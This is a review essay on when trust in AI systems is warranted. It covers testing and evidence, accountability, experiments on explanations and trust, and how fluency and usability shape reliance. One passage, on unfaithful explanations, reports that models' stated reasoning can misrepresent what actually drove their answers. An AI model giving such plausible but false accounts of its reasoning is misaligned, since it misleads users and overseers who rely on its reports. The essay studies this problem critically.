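Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its general accuracy than on being able to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They also argue that any useful discussion of trust in an AI system must specify what the system is trusted to do, which they call the contract. One contract might be "mention every clause that could cost the tenant more than a month's rent" and another "treat applicants of different races equally", and a system may fulfil one but not the other.

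Durán and Jongsma's own proposal, computational reliabilism, is an account of how people can justifiably believe an opaque system's results. They took it from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. A doctor may believe the chemotherapy dose that a system recommends if the system is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She can learn this partly from tests in which developers compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result reflects the model's core features or only one of its simplifying assumptions. She can also use the record of successes and failures in earlier uses and the judgement of experts in the field.

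This is sensible, but "most of the time" is a low standard for chemotherapy. A system that gets 95 doses in 100 right meets that standard, yet a doctor who knows only its success rate can't tell which five patients are in danger. She also needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, sets out more exactly what evidence about behaviour would have to look like. He treats an AI system as a function $f$ that maps inputs to outputs. A contract $C$ specifies the inputs the system will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. The question for a user is how likely the system is to fulfil the contract, given the evidence $B$ that she has about its behaviour:

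$$P(f \text{ fulfils } C \mid B)$$

Shen calls each item of evidence a behaviour certificate, which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the system will do. For example, a tester rotates a picture that an image classifier had identified correctly, and the classifier gets it wrong. The tester concludes that it will probably misidentify other rotated pictures. Shen suggests grading certificates from one to five on how well the conclusion follows from the observation, how relevant it is to the contract and how easily people can understand it. A mathematical proof about a model might score five on the first criterion and low on the other two.

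Shen then asks how much access a person needs to judge a system. Some people don't know that a system is making decisions about them. Others know, but can run it only in limited ways. Developers can usually run it as often as they like on any inputs, and some people can also see how it works inside. Shen argues that being able to run a system at will is enough to judge whether to trust it, because a person can then check any contract about its behaviour, so seeing inside is not necessary. He argues that seeing inside is also not enough for complex systems, just as software engineers don't trust a large program from reading its code and insist on running tests.

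Much of this follows from how Shen defines his terms. If trust is only about behaviour, a person who could observe all the behaviour that matters would need nothing else. In practice she can observe only a sample, and Shen concedes that the effort may be enormous. The café owner can run her assistant as often as she likes, but she can't check its summaries unless she knows what is in the leases. Even if she had the right answers, she would learn little about rare failures from a small sample. An assistant that leaves something important out of one summary in ten has about a 12 per cent chance of summarising twenty leases without such an omission. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 leases in a row with no omission. Few customers could do this, so most depend on other people's tests.

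### When tests stop being evidence

Jacovi and colleagues use "extrinsic trust" to mean trust that comes from a system's observed behaviour, and describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. A good test result is a reason to expect good performance only under three conditions, any of which can fail: the test cases resemble the cases the system will later handle, the answers used for marking are right, and the score measures what the user cares about.

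Conditions change most obviously when a system is moved to a new place. Shen notes that developers of early medical models often tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Durán and Jongsma observe that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Conditions can also change while a system stays where it is, because patients, leases or laws change. The comparison with medicines is therefore too reassuring, since aspirin is the same compound every year, whereas testers have to recertify an assistant after every update.

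Knowing how a system works can reveal failures that testing misses. Shen describes an image classifier that labelled pictures as "chocolate sauce" when they contained spoons. A test on pictures similar to the training set could easily miss this, since sauce and spoons tend to appear together. Someone who knows that the classifier depends on spoons can predict, without testing it, that it will fail on a jar of sauce with no spoon or on a spoon in a bowl of soup.

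A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld it from asthmatic patients, and some might have died. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger, because further records from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern. Researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

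Those who favour testing over explanation reply that the network accurately predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. They would restrict each system to the decisions for which someone has tested it. That is good advice, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ. In this case, researchers noticed because they had also trained a rule-based model on the same records, and one of its readable rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death, which made no medical sense. They inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern. Examining how a model works, even a simpler model trained on the same data, is thus one way, and sometimes the only practical one, to find limits that ordinary tests do not reveal.

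The other difficulty is that users have to trust the testers. A developer can choose easy cases, publish its best results and leave out the rest. Jacovi and colleagues point out that if an expert has examined the system on the user's behalf, whether to believe the expert is a question of trust between people. The expert may also have nothing to lose from being wrong. This looks like the regress that Durán and Jongsma raise as an objection to transparency, except that here trust in the system depends on trust in the test, which depends on trust in the tester, which depends on trust in whoever vouches for her.

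The regress has no perfect end in either case, but tests have a practical advantage because a rival laboratory or a regulator can repeat them on new cases, and anyone with access to the system can look for a counterexample. Users need only some reason to think that a dishonest tester would have been caught, rather than certainty that the tester is honest. Whether they have such a reason depends on who is accountable for what.

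### Knowing who answers for it

Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, treats opacity as a problem of accountability. He asks who is responsible when a program screens out every woman who applied for a job, or rates a defendant as dangerous without giving a reason. A rejected applicant wants to know whom she can challenge and who will put things right, even if she has no interest in neural networks.

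Durán and Jongsma argue that people can be held responsible for using a system without understanding its mechanism. Doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners, including mistakes that the scanners cause, although few could fully explain how one works. A doctor can answer for an AI system in the same way if she has enough control over it and knows enough about how to use it. She should know its shortcomings and has to be able to explain to a patient what each treatment would involve, but she doesn't have to explain the algorithm.

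Von Eschenbach reaches a similar position, which considerably softens his original argument. Because technical explanations will help only some people, he proposes placing trust in the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines around a system. A patient may not understand a model herself, but she trusts her doctor, who trusts a technician who can interpret the model's explanations. Kara, in an overview for the Technical University of Munich, similarly argues that trust in AI depends on who developed a system, who profits from it and which rules apply to it.

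Shen shows that trusting an AI system offered to the public is more complicated than trusting a tool, because the user must also decide whether to trust the company that offers it. The company and the user each have their own view of how well the system works. She may agree that it is accurate but doubt that it is fair, and have no way to give it less control over the decision. Shen notes that two countries can each be quite sure that the other's nuclear weapons work without trusting each other. A tenant who uses a contract assistant built for letting agents could be in a similar, though milder, position.

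Knowing who answers for a system is probably not always necessary for appropriate trust, though premise 2 would require it. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know how much wear it has had, and gains little from knowing who made it. Similarly, if a program has passed thousands of public tests, its users may have excellent grounds for trusting it even if they don't know who wrote it.

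For most commercial AI systems, though, customers can't inspect the tests, so part of their evidence that a system works is the company's accountability for errors. A company that must pay for a missed renewal clause has a reason to look for such errors before its customers find them. If its terms of service disclaim all liability, the café owner loses that reason for confidence and any hope of compensation. Accountability is still only indirect evidence about performance, because a fully liable firm can be incompetent, or rich enough to treat damages as a cost of doing business.

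### When to stop checking

So far, the discussion has treated trust as something like a belief about how well a system will perform. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes another form of trust, in which we rely on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. A person who trusts the ground walks across it thinking about other things. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she still relies on the ground because she has nowhere else to step, but she does not trust it, so she examines each spot before putting her weight on it. Nguyen also quotes a trail-running manual's advice not to trust wooden bridges. Runners may still cross them, but should slow down and pay attention.

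Nguyen does not think that this is the only form of trust, and he allows that it comes in degrees. A person can question something now and then and still trust it, as long as she generally doesn't. Careful thought can lead to this kind of trust, but the trust begins when she stops questioning. In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators who trusted the automation more also monitored it less, whereas Nguyen considers not checking to be part of trust itself.

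If Nguyen is right, a café owner who compares every summary with the full lease doesn't trust her assistant, however high she scores it on a questionnaire. She may be behaving sensibly, especially in her first month with it. But extra checking won't amount to appropriate trust in his sense, because each time she checks, she is not trusting the assistant. A designer who tried to produce well-placed trust by making users verify every output would be undermining that goal.

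Nguyen argues that people with limited attention have to take this attitude towards many things, since nobody could function while questioning every step, message and calendar entry. This is a problem for any version of premise 2 that requires users to keep examining a system for as long as they use it, but it leaves room for a version that requires them to understand enough to decide when it is reasonable to stop. The café owner might have good grounds to stop checking rents and dates while she keeps reading the renewal clauses herself. She would then trust one function unquestioningly and rely on another with care, which is close to what Lee and See meant when they asked for trust to be specific.

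The unquestioning attitude also makes changing conditions a bigger problem, because someone who has stopped thinking about a system's reliability is less likely to notice that it has declined. She needs an outside warning, such as a notice that the model has changed or that her lease is unlike those in the tests. Climbers trust their ropes while climbing, but they inspect them on the ground and retire them after a hard fall.

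### What the user needs to know, and what others can know for her

Premise 2 survives only as a requirement about limits. A person has good grounds for trusting a system with a task only if somebody has evidence of how it performs on tasks of that kind, she has reason to believe that person, and she knows roughly which tasks the evidence doesn't cover. She can rely on others for the evidence, as in Hardwig's account. But she can't rely on them entirely to judge whether it covers her task, because she is often the only one who knows what she is about to use the system for; the developer doesn't know, for example, that her lease is for a converted railway arch with a right of way through the kitchen.

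The café owner also has to understand the output well enough to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are acting for the sake of safety, and both can accept that the algorithm is right. Similarly, the café owner may learn from an entirely reliable summary that her lease renews for five years, but whether that is good news depends on her plans for the café.

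Knowing how a system works matters mainly for developers and testers, who need to anticipate failures that their data don't contain. How much they need to know depends on the stakes and on how quickly anyone would notice an error. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who reads an alert can catch some errors that a system acting alone would carry through. Mitchell, in *Philosophy & Technology*, similarly concludes that opacity alone should not entirely prevent people from trusting AI, and leaves other possible objections open.

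With premise 2 revised in this way, premise 3 is no longer true of all AI systems. Shen mentions aircraft collision systems, which operate without human intervention. People can have good grounds for trusting such a system if engineers have tested it thoroughly in the conditions where it will operate. Premise 3 is still true of many uses of general-purpose chatbots. When the café owner asks one to work out her tax, she may have no evidence of how well it handles such questions and no idea who would be held responsible for a mistake. The argument's conclusion then holds for her tax calculation, although it may not hold for the same chatbot's summary of her lease.

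She needs only a small part of the necessary understanding herself. For the contract assistant, it might fit in a short notice beside the summary: "An independent law firm tested this version in March on 3,000 shop leases. The assistant missed a costly clause in about one lease in fifty, mostly in the schedules at the back. Nobody has tested it on leases for land." She could read that in fifteen seconds without knowing what a neural network is, and then read the schedules herself.

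## What explanations do to trust, and how much is too much

A short notice of test results can show the café owner where her contract assistant tends to fail. Most explanations that researchers have studied instead address why a system gave a particular answer. They might highlight the words that most influenced the answer, list the weight the system gave each fact, or give reasons in ordinary sentences. The hope is that she will understand how the system reaches its answers and notice when one rests on bad grounds, so that she relies on the assistant when it is right and on her own judgment when it is wrong.

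Each step can fail, and they all assume that the explanation describes what the system actually did, which can be false. Much of the evidence also comes from simple prediction models and from language models that are small by current standards, so it may not apply to the assistants people use now.

### From explanation to understanding

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested the first step on 199 people recruited online in August 2018. They had to understand an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong accept to strong reject. The algorithm weighted 15 attributes, such as test scores, and added them up.

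One group of participants saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups each used a different interface. The "white-box" interfaces had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to a decision, while the "black-box" interfaces showed only the applicants and the decisions. The static versions let people browse a fixed set of applicants, and the interactive versions let them change an applicant's details and see the effect on the decision.

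Everyone then took a 12-question quiz, which asked, for example, which of three applicants had the best chance. Most people would guess that higher grades help, so Cheng and colleagues also hid the names of three attributes and asked what raising each of them would do. Participants could answer those questions only from what they had learned about the algorithm. The averages below follow from the published regression results:

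| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Trust (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Three of the four interfaces clearly improved understanding. The gain from the fourth, the static black-box version, was too small to rule out chance. Letting people experiment helped more than showing them the weights, but took them about five minutes longer. Even with the best interface, people answered fewer than eight of 12 questions correctly, although the algorithm was among the simplest in machine learning.

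People's ratings of their own understanding did not always match their quiz scores. The interactive versions raised both, but the white-box versions raised only the scores. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the weights may have made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. Participants with more technical experience said they understood the algorithm better but did not score significantly higher.

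More detail can also make a system harder to understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw this formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used two features of a flat for some people and eight for others. All the versions predicted the same prices for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

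Participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, but those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The eight-feature formula described the model completely and accurately, but it gave people more information than they could use.

### From understanding to trust

In the admissions experiment, the explanations made no significant difference to trust, although some raised quiz scores by half. Participants' comments suggest this was because they had objections that a bar chart of weights doesn't answer. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however many factors it took into account. Others thought an algorithm would miss exceptional cases, or wanted to put their case to a person.

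The participants may have been right to leave their trust unchanged. Nobody told them how well the admitted students later did, so those who understood the algorithm had learned what it rewards but not whether it chooses well. A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust in it, so it would be worrying if explanations raised trust in every study.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of systems that don't generate text or images. It found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust (0.196 in its table and 0.194 in its text). This is weak on the scale the paper uses, though its abstract calls it moderate. Differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

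The results also varied widely between studies, and about 78 per cent of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Judging by the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in most settings is roughly between 0 and 0.4, so a designer who adds an explanation to a new product can't count on the average. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and the correlation would be just as high if explanations made people trust bad systems.

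The results may be mixed because explanations affect trust in two opposite ways. *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust* found that employees who saw an AI system as transparent considered it more effective, which raised their trust, but that transparency also made them uncomfortable, which lowered it. If the two effects are similar in size, a study will find no overall effect on trust.

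People may also care more about who made a system than about how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped develop a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of data sources and calculations, but it had little effect on their experience or on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had built it, rather than a profit-seeking company.

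### How much information is too much

The idea that both too little and too much explanation reduce trust comes largely from Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). A dispute in a large university class prompted the paper. Students noticed that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The instructor calmed them by promising to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when he published the original and corrected grades side by side.

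Kizilcec recreated this situation in an online course where students marked one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for how harsh and how accurate the markers were. Of the 120 students who took part, he analysed the 103 who had also graded their own essays and submitted them on time. Each received a grade with one of three levels of explanation, chosen at random:

- **Low (39 students):** a single sentence saying that this was the grade their peers had given them.
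- **Medium (34 students):** an explanation that the algorithm had adjusted the grade for the markers' bias and accuracy.
- **High (30 students):** the same explanation, plus the individual grades from each marker and how the algorithm had turned them into the final grade.

The students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if they had given themselves a grade more than two points above the one they received.

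| Explanation | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among people who were disappointed, trust rose with some explanation and fell with more. Kizilcec took this as initial evidence of a bell-shaped relation between transparency and trust, and concluded that designers should avoid both too little and too much transparency.

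The sample is small for such a broad conclusion. Judging by the published statistics, only about 15 to 20 disappointed students were in each of the low- and high-transparency groups. Transparency had no significant effect on trust across all 103 students, and Kizilcec found no effect on those who got the grade they expected. His main result is that the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students disappeared at the medium level. But compared with the low level, trust at the medium level was 0.70 points higher among the disappointed and 0.48 points lower among the satisfied, so some of what looks like reassurance may be chance variation in the satisfied group.

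The study also probably varied the kind of information, not just the amount. The medium explanation described a procedure and presented it as a way to make grades fairer. The high one added the raw grades, which are evidence about the result. A student who reads that an algorithm has corrected for harsh markers may feel better, then feel worse on seeing how little one marker thought of her essay. Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades may have drawn attention back to the disappointing outcome. If so, a longer explanation of the procedure might not have reduced trust, whereas showing the raw grades alone might have reduced it considerably.

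He also suggests that the extra information confused people, and students did rate their understanding lower at the high level than at the medium one. But this rating is one of the four parts of the trust score, so a fall in it would lower the score even if the students' other answers stayed the same.

Kizilcec didn't measure whether the grades were right, which is the study's most serious limitation for anyone interested in appropriate trust. Students who lost trust after seeing the individual marks may have had good reason to. In that case, the high level of explanation was the most useful of the three, although the medium level kept people content. A developer who picks the amount of explanation that produces the most trust is not looking for Allan and colleagues' Goldilocks zone, where a system is no more persuasive than it is accurate.

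Later research hasn't established how trust changes as transparency increases. *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity* notes that some studies have found that transparency raises trust, others that it makes no difference, and others that trust rises and then falls. Kizilcec's result may help explain the disagreement. In his data, explanations seemed to matter only to people who got an unwelcome surprise, and most studies don't record whether the output surprised anyone.

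He proposes that interfaces could offer an explanation only when a result is likely to confuse the user, so that everyone else has less to read. This would help the café owner if the assistant called a clause dangerous that she had thought routine. But it wouldn't help with the renewal clause the assistant left out, because the summary would look the way she expected and she would have no reason to ask for more.

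### From understanding to better decisions

The flat-price experiments also tested whether people who understood the model made better use of it. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary flats, so they would have done best to follow it. Participants who saw the simple two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although in the first experiment they said they were more confident that the model was right.

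Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then showed people two odd flats. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million for three, and did not account for how few people would live there, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula had the cause of the error on the screen, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see it. Their price estimates were also worse than that group's on the other flat, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had no model did better on that flat than people who had a model.

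A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave much the same results. The next two experiments suggest why. When people estimated every price before they met the model, those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. And when a message pointed out that a flat had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People seem to have been so busy with the numbers that they didn't notice the three bathrooms. If so, telling them about the layout was more useful than showing them the whole formula.

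Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* why earlier research made explanations look more useful than this. In the studies they reviewed, the AI was usually much better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

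Suppose an explanation makes people accept an extra ten per cent of the advice they disagree with, right or wrong alike. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and the person in the other 20, the person will gain eight right answers and lose two, so the explanation will look like a success. If each is right in 50, the person will gain five and lose five, and the same explanation won't improve their accuracy.

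Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that the AI and the average person did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Some participants saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

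On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89 per cent of the time. When an explanation of the recommended answer was added, the figure was 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects cancelled out in the average. On the book reviews, explanations instead helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to be wary.

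They also tried a version that argued for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, as the designers intended, but their final answers were no better, since doubting the AI doesn't tell someone the right answer. On the law questions, 63 per cent of those who saw this version found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the two groups did about equally well. A product team that relied on user ratings would have kept the explanations, believing that they improved people's answers.

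Transparency has helped in some experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used a more transparent automated aid more accurately and rated it more trustworthy and usable. Information about the aid's confidence did not improve accuracy, which is nearly the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency led to more correct rejections.

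So the second step can work, but it is hard to say when, because these experiments differ in the task, the kind of explanation and the participants. Still, the flat-price and beer-review results show that a developer can't infer better decisions from better understanding, or from users asking for explanations and enjoying them.

### Explanations from newer language models

A language model can write a better explanation than a highlighted phrase. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether these better explanations help, using university students and two language models from 2025. They chose difficult questions that the AI answered correctly six times in ten.

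In the first task of one study, 27 students had to work out which of eight patterns completed a grid. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The analysis covered only cases in which a student had first disagreed with the AI, and in those cases the explanation made little difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 65 to 62 per cent.

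A second study on the same kind of puzzle divided 100 students into five groups. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation from a language model reached the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each answer.

The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so it is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. Each group had 20 students with four wrong answers each, or 80 attempts, and the totals were about 13 successes in one group and 30 in the other. The comparison was also not clean, because the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a small network that researchers had trained on such puzzles. Cohen and colleagues selected the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy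 the same, so one group's errors may have been easier to catch.

On LSAT questions, the order reversed. Eighty students worked with answers from GPT-5, and those who saw its written explanations were the most accurate and recovered from the most errors. They did better than students who saw probabilities, and better than students who saw the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used. (The paper gives an identical test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

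Cohen and colleagues conclude that no form of support was consistently best. They offer several reasons, which their experiments can't separate. One is that students have to turn a verbal explanation of shapes back into a picture, whereas an argument is already in words. Another is that the probabilities differed in quality. In the puzzles, the network often spread its probabilities over several answers, which hinted to students that the answer was uncertain. On the law questions, GPT-5 often gave a wrong answer with a confidence figure close to 100%. That figure was then worse than no help, and only the content of the explanation could reveal the mistake.

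Another possible reason is that the model had to comment on every answer choice, so students had a short account of the right answer even when the model recommended a different one. Similarly, an assistant could give the café owner its opinion of a clause and also explain how the clause could be harmless and how it could hurt her. She could then compare both readings with the lease. How much time this would take her, and whether a partial explanation would work as well, depends on how hard it is to check the readings.

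### When the explanation is not the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its output. The formula in the flat-price experiments was perfectly faithful because the formula was the model. Explanations of larger systems rarely are. The highlights in the review experiments came from LIME, a program that removes words from a review at random, records how the AI's verdict changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The highlighted words are the ones with the most weight in that formula. They are a reasonable guide to which words mattered, but not to how the AI combined them. Atf and Lewis point out, in a separate article on why explanations may fail to increase trust, that a model built to explain another can make the same predictions without computing them in the same way.

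A language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer. The contract assistant might call a clause harmless because most clauses with that heading are harmless, and then write that it is harmless because the tenant can leave after a year. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin which found that this reasoning can also misrepresent the real basis of an answer, even though it looks like a direct view of how the model reached it.

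The café owner could test this explanation the way engineers test theirs, by deleting the sentence that lets her leave after a year and seeing whether the assistant still calls the clause harmless. But few users will ever do this, and she would learn about only one explanation.

How much this matters depends on what she wants the explanation for. If she wants to know whether the clause is harmless, she can check that the lease lets her leave after a year. The stated reason is useful if it is true and relevant, even if it didn't influence the model. This may be why written explanations helped on the law questions, since the students had the whole argument in front of them. But if she wants to predict what the assistant will do with her next lease, an unfaithful explanation will mislead her, because she will expect the assistant to look for early exits when it actually relies on headings. The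 same is true of a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether a program counted her age against her. An acceptable reason that had no influence on the decision would be worse for her than no explanation. Developers also face this problem when they use such tools to examine their own models.

The law questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues are an extreme case, because the explanations had no connection with how the AI reached its recommendations. RoBERTa chose the answers, but the researchers took the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and made up the arguments for the others. These explanations still made people more likely to accept a recommendation, including when it was wrong. The participants responded to a short, well-written argument beside an answer, and a good writer can supply one for almost any answer.

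## How ease of use, fluent answers and visible errors shift trust

A well-written argument can make an AI answer more convincing without making it more accurate. So can a quick reply, a tidy page and a friendly tone, which also make a system more pleasant to use. Errors can reduce trust, but only if the user notices them.

### Where usability enters trust

Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the connection down as a formula. Their paper was a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it describes how far a user will trust a system in a given setting, whether or not she should. They multiply three quantities:

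$$\text{trust} = \text{user trust potential} \times \text{user experience} \times \text{perceived technical trustworthiness}$$

User trust potential is a person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on her personality, culture, age and experience. User experience is mainly usability. Perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT) is her opinion of nine characteristics of the system, including its accuracy, security and explainability. For each characteristic, Stanton and Jensen divide its measured value $m_c$ by the risk of the setting $r$, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then weight the result by $p_c$, which is how much the characteristic matters to the user as a share of the total:

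$$\text{PTT} = \sum_{c=1}^{9} p_c \times \frac{m_c}{r}$$

The draft compares a doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical care unit with a student using a program that picks music. Both systems are 90 per cent accurate. The risk is 10 for the doctor and 2 for the student, whose worst outcome is a song he dislikes. Dividing accuracy by risk gives a score of 0.09 for her and 0.45 for him. Accuracy also has 9 of the doctor's 65 importance points and 9 of the student's 44. It therefore adds about 0.012 to her perceived technical trustworthiness and 0.092 to his, over seven times as much. (The draft gives 0.011 for the doctor because of a division error.)

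Neither example includes a value for user experience, so suppose the café owner is choosing between two contract assistants and her trust potential is 1. The first scores 0.3 for perceived technical trustworthiness and 0.9 for user experience, so her trust in it is 0.27. The second scores 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.24. She trusts the first more, although she thinks it is technically worse, because the scores are multiplied and ease of use can therefore make up for doubts about accuracy.

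Stanton and Jensen call the multiplication illustrative, and they list how usability affects trust among the questions that still need research. Under their formula, even a perfect system can't score above 0.1 for technical trustworthiness when the risk is 10. The formula also treats user experience and technical trustworthiness as independent, yet Stanton and Jensen suggest measuring usability partly by the number of errors, so a wrong answer could count twice. NIST withdrew the report on 4 January 2023 while it was still a draft, so the model is better read as a list of things that may matter than as a tested theory or official guidance.

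There is some evidence that people who rate a system as more usable also tend to trust it more (Acemyan and Kortum, 2012, *The Relationship Between Trust and Usability in Systems*). This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Ease of use may create trust, people may find a system easier to use because they already trust it, or people may rate a good system highly on both. Only the first would worry a designer who wants people to trust a system as much as it deserves.

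An experiment by Liang and others comes closer to separating ease from quality. As *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes it, people did search tasks with both Bing Chat and the ordinary Bing search engine. They performed about equally well with each, but with the chatbot they made less effort, were more satisfied and felt more successful. A café owner who gets through her lease in a minute may likewise feel that she has understood it better than if she had struggled with it for an hour.

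### Cues that are cheap to produce

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) use the term trustworthiness cue for anything a person takes as a sign of how much a system deserves trust, such as an accuracy figure, a certificate, a company's name or a neat layout. They call a cue warranted if it reflects the system's trustworthiness, and expensive if faking it would take a lot of money or effort. A good result in an independent law firm's test of 3,000 leases is an expensive cue, because a developer with a poor assistant could not easily get one, though it could easily use a professional typeface.

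Language models have made some cues of careful work much easier to produce. A page of clear prose with headings and references used to be fair evidence that somebody had done the reading, because it was hard to write one otherwise. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for systematic literature reviews, in which researchers search for all the studies on a question and combine their findings. A model can now produce a fluent, well-organised review full of citations, and readers may struggle to tell it from one that a researcher has checked. The café owner's half-page summary has the same problem, because it looks like the work of someone who read all forty pages.

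People do seem to use surface features when choosing between AI explanations. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which teams of experienced players saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates. They then measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature predicted which explanation a team would choose. Quotation marks alone predicted the choice 70 per cent of the time, and word overlap between the explanation and the question did so 63 per cent of the time. Both were weak predictors of whether the answer was right. Another language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was a better predictor, at 76 per cent. But most ratings of this kind did little to predict which explanation the players would choose.

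Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more likely to be right, and players were more likely to choose them. In one round, one AI supported a team's guess with 95 per cent confidence, but the team switched to the other AI's answer, given with 80 per cent confidence, because a player trusted its citation more. The new answer was correct. So some cues in the text of an answer are informative. A citation is harder to fake than a confident tone if the reader can see the cited text, as the players could and as the café owner can with her lease.

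### Fluency, length, speed and warmth

Fluency, or how easily an answer can be taken in, probably matters because people find it hard to separate how well an answer reads from whether it is right. Yazan and colleagues describe research by Mayerhofer and others in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". An answer should at least do both, but false statements often do too.

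Length has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Allan and colleagues' participants responded to confidence labels in much the same way.

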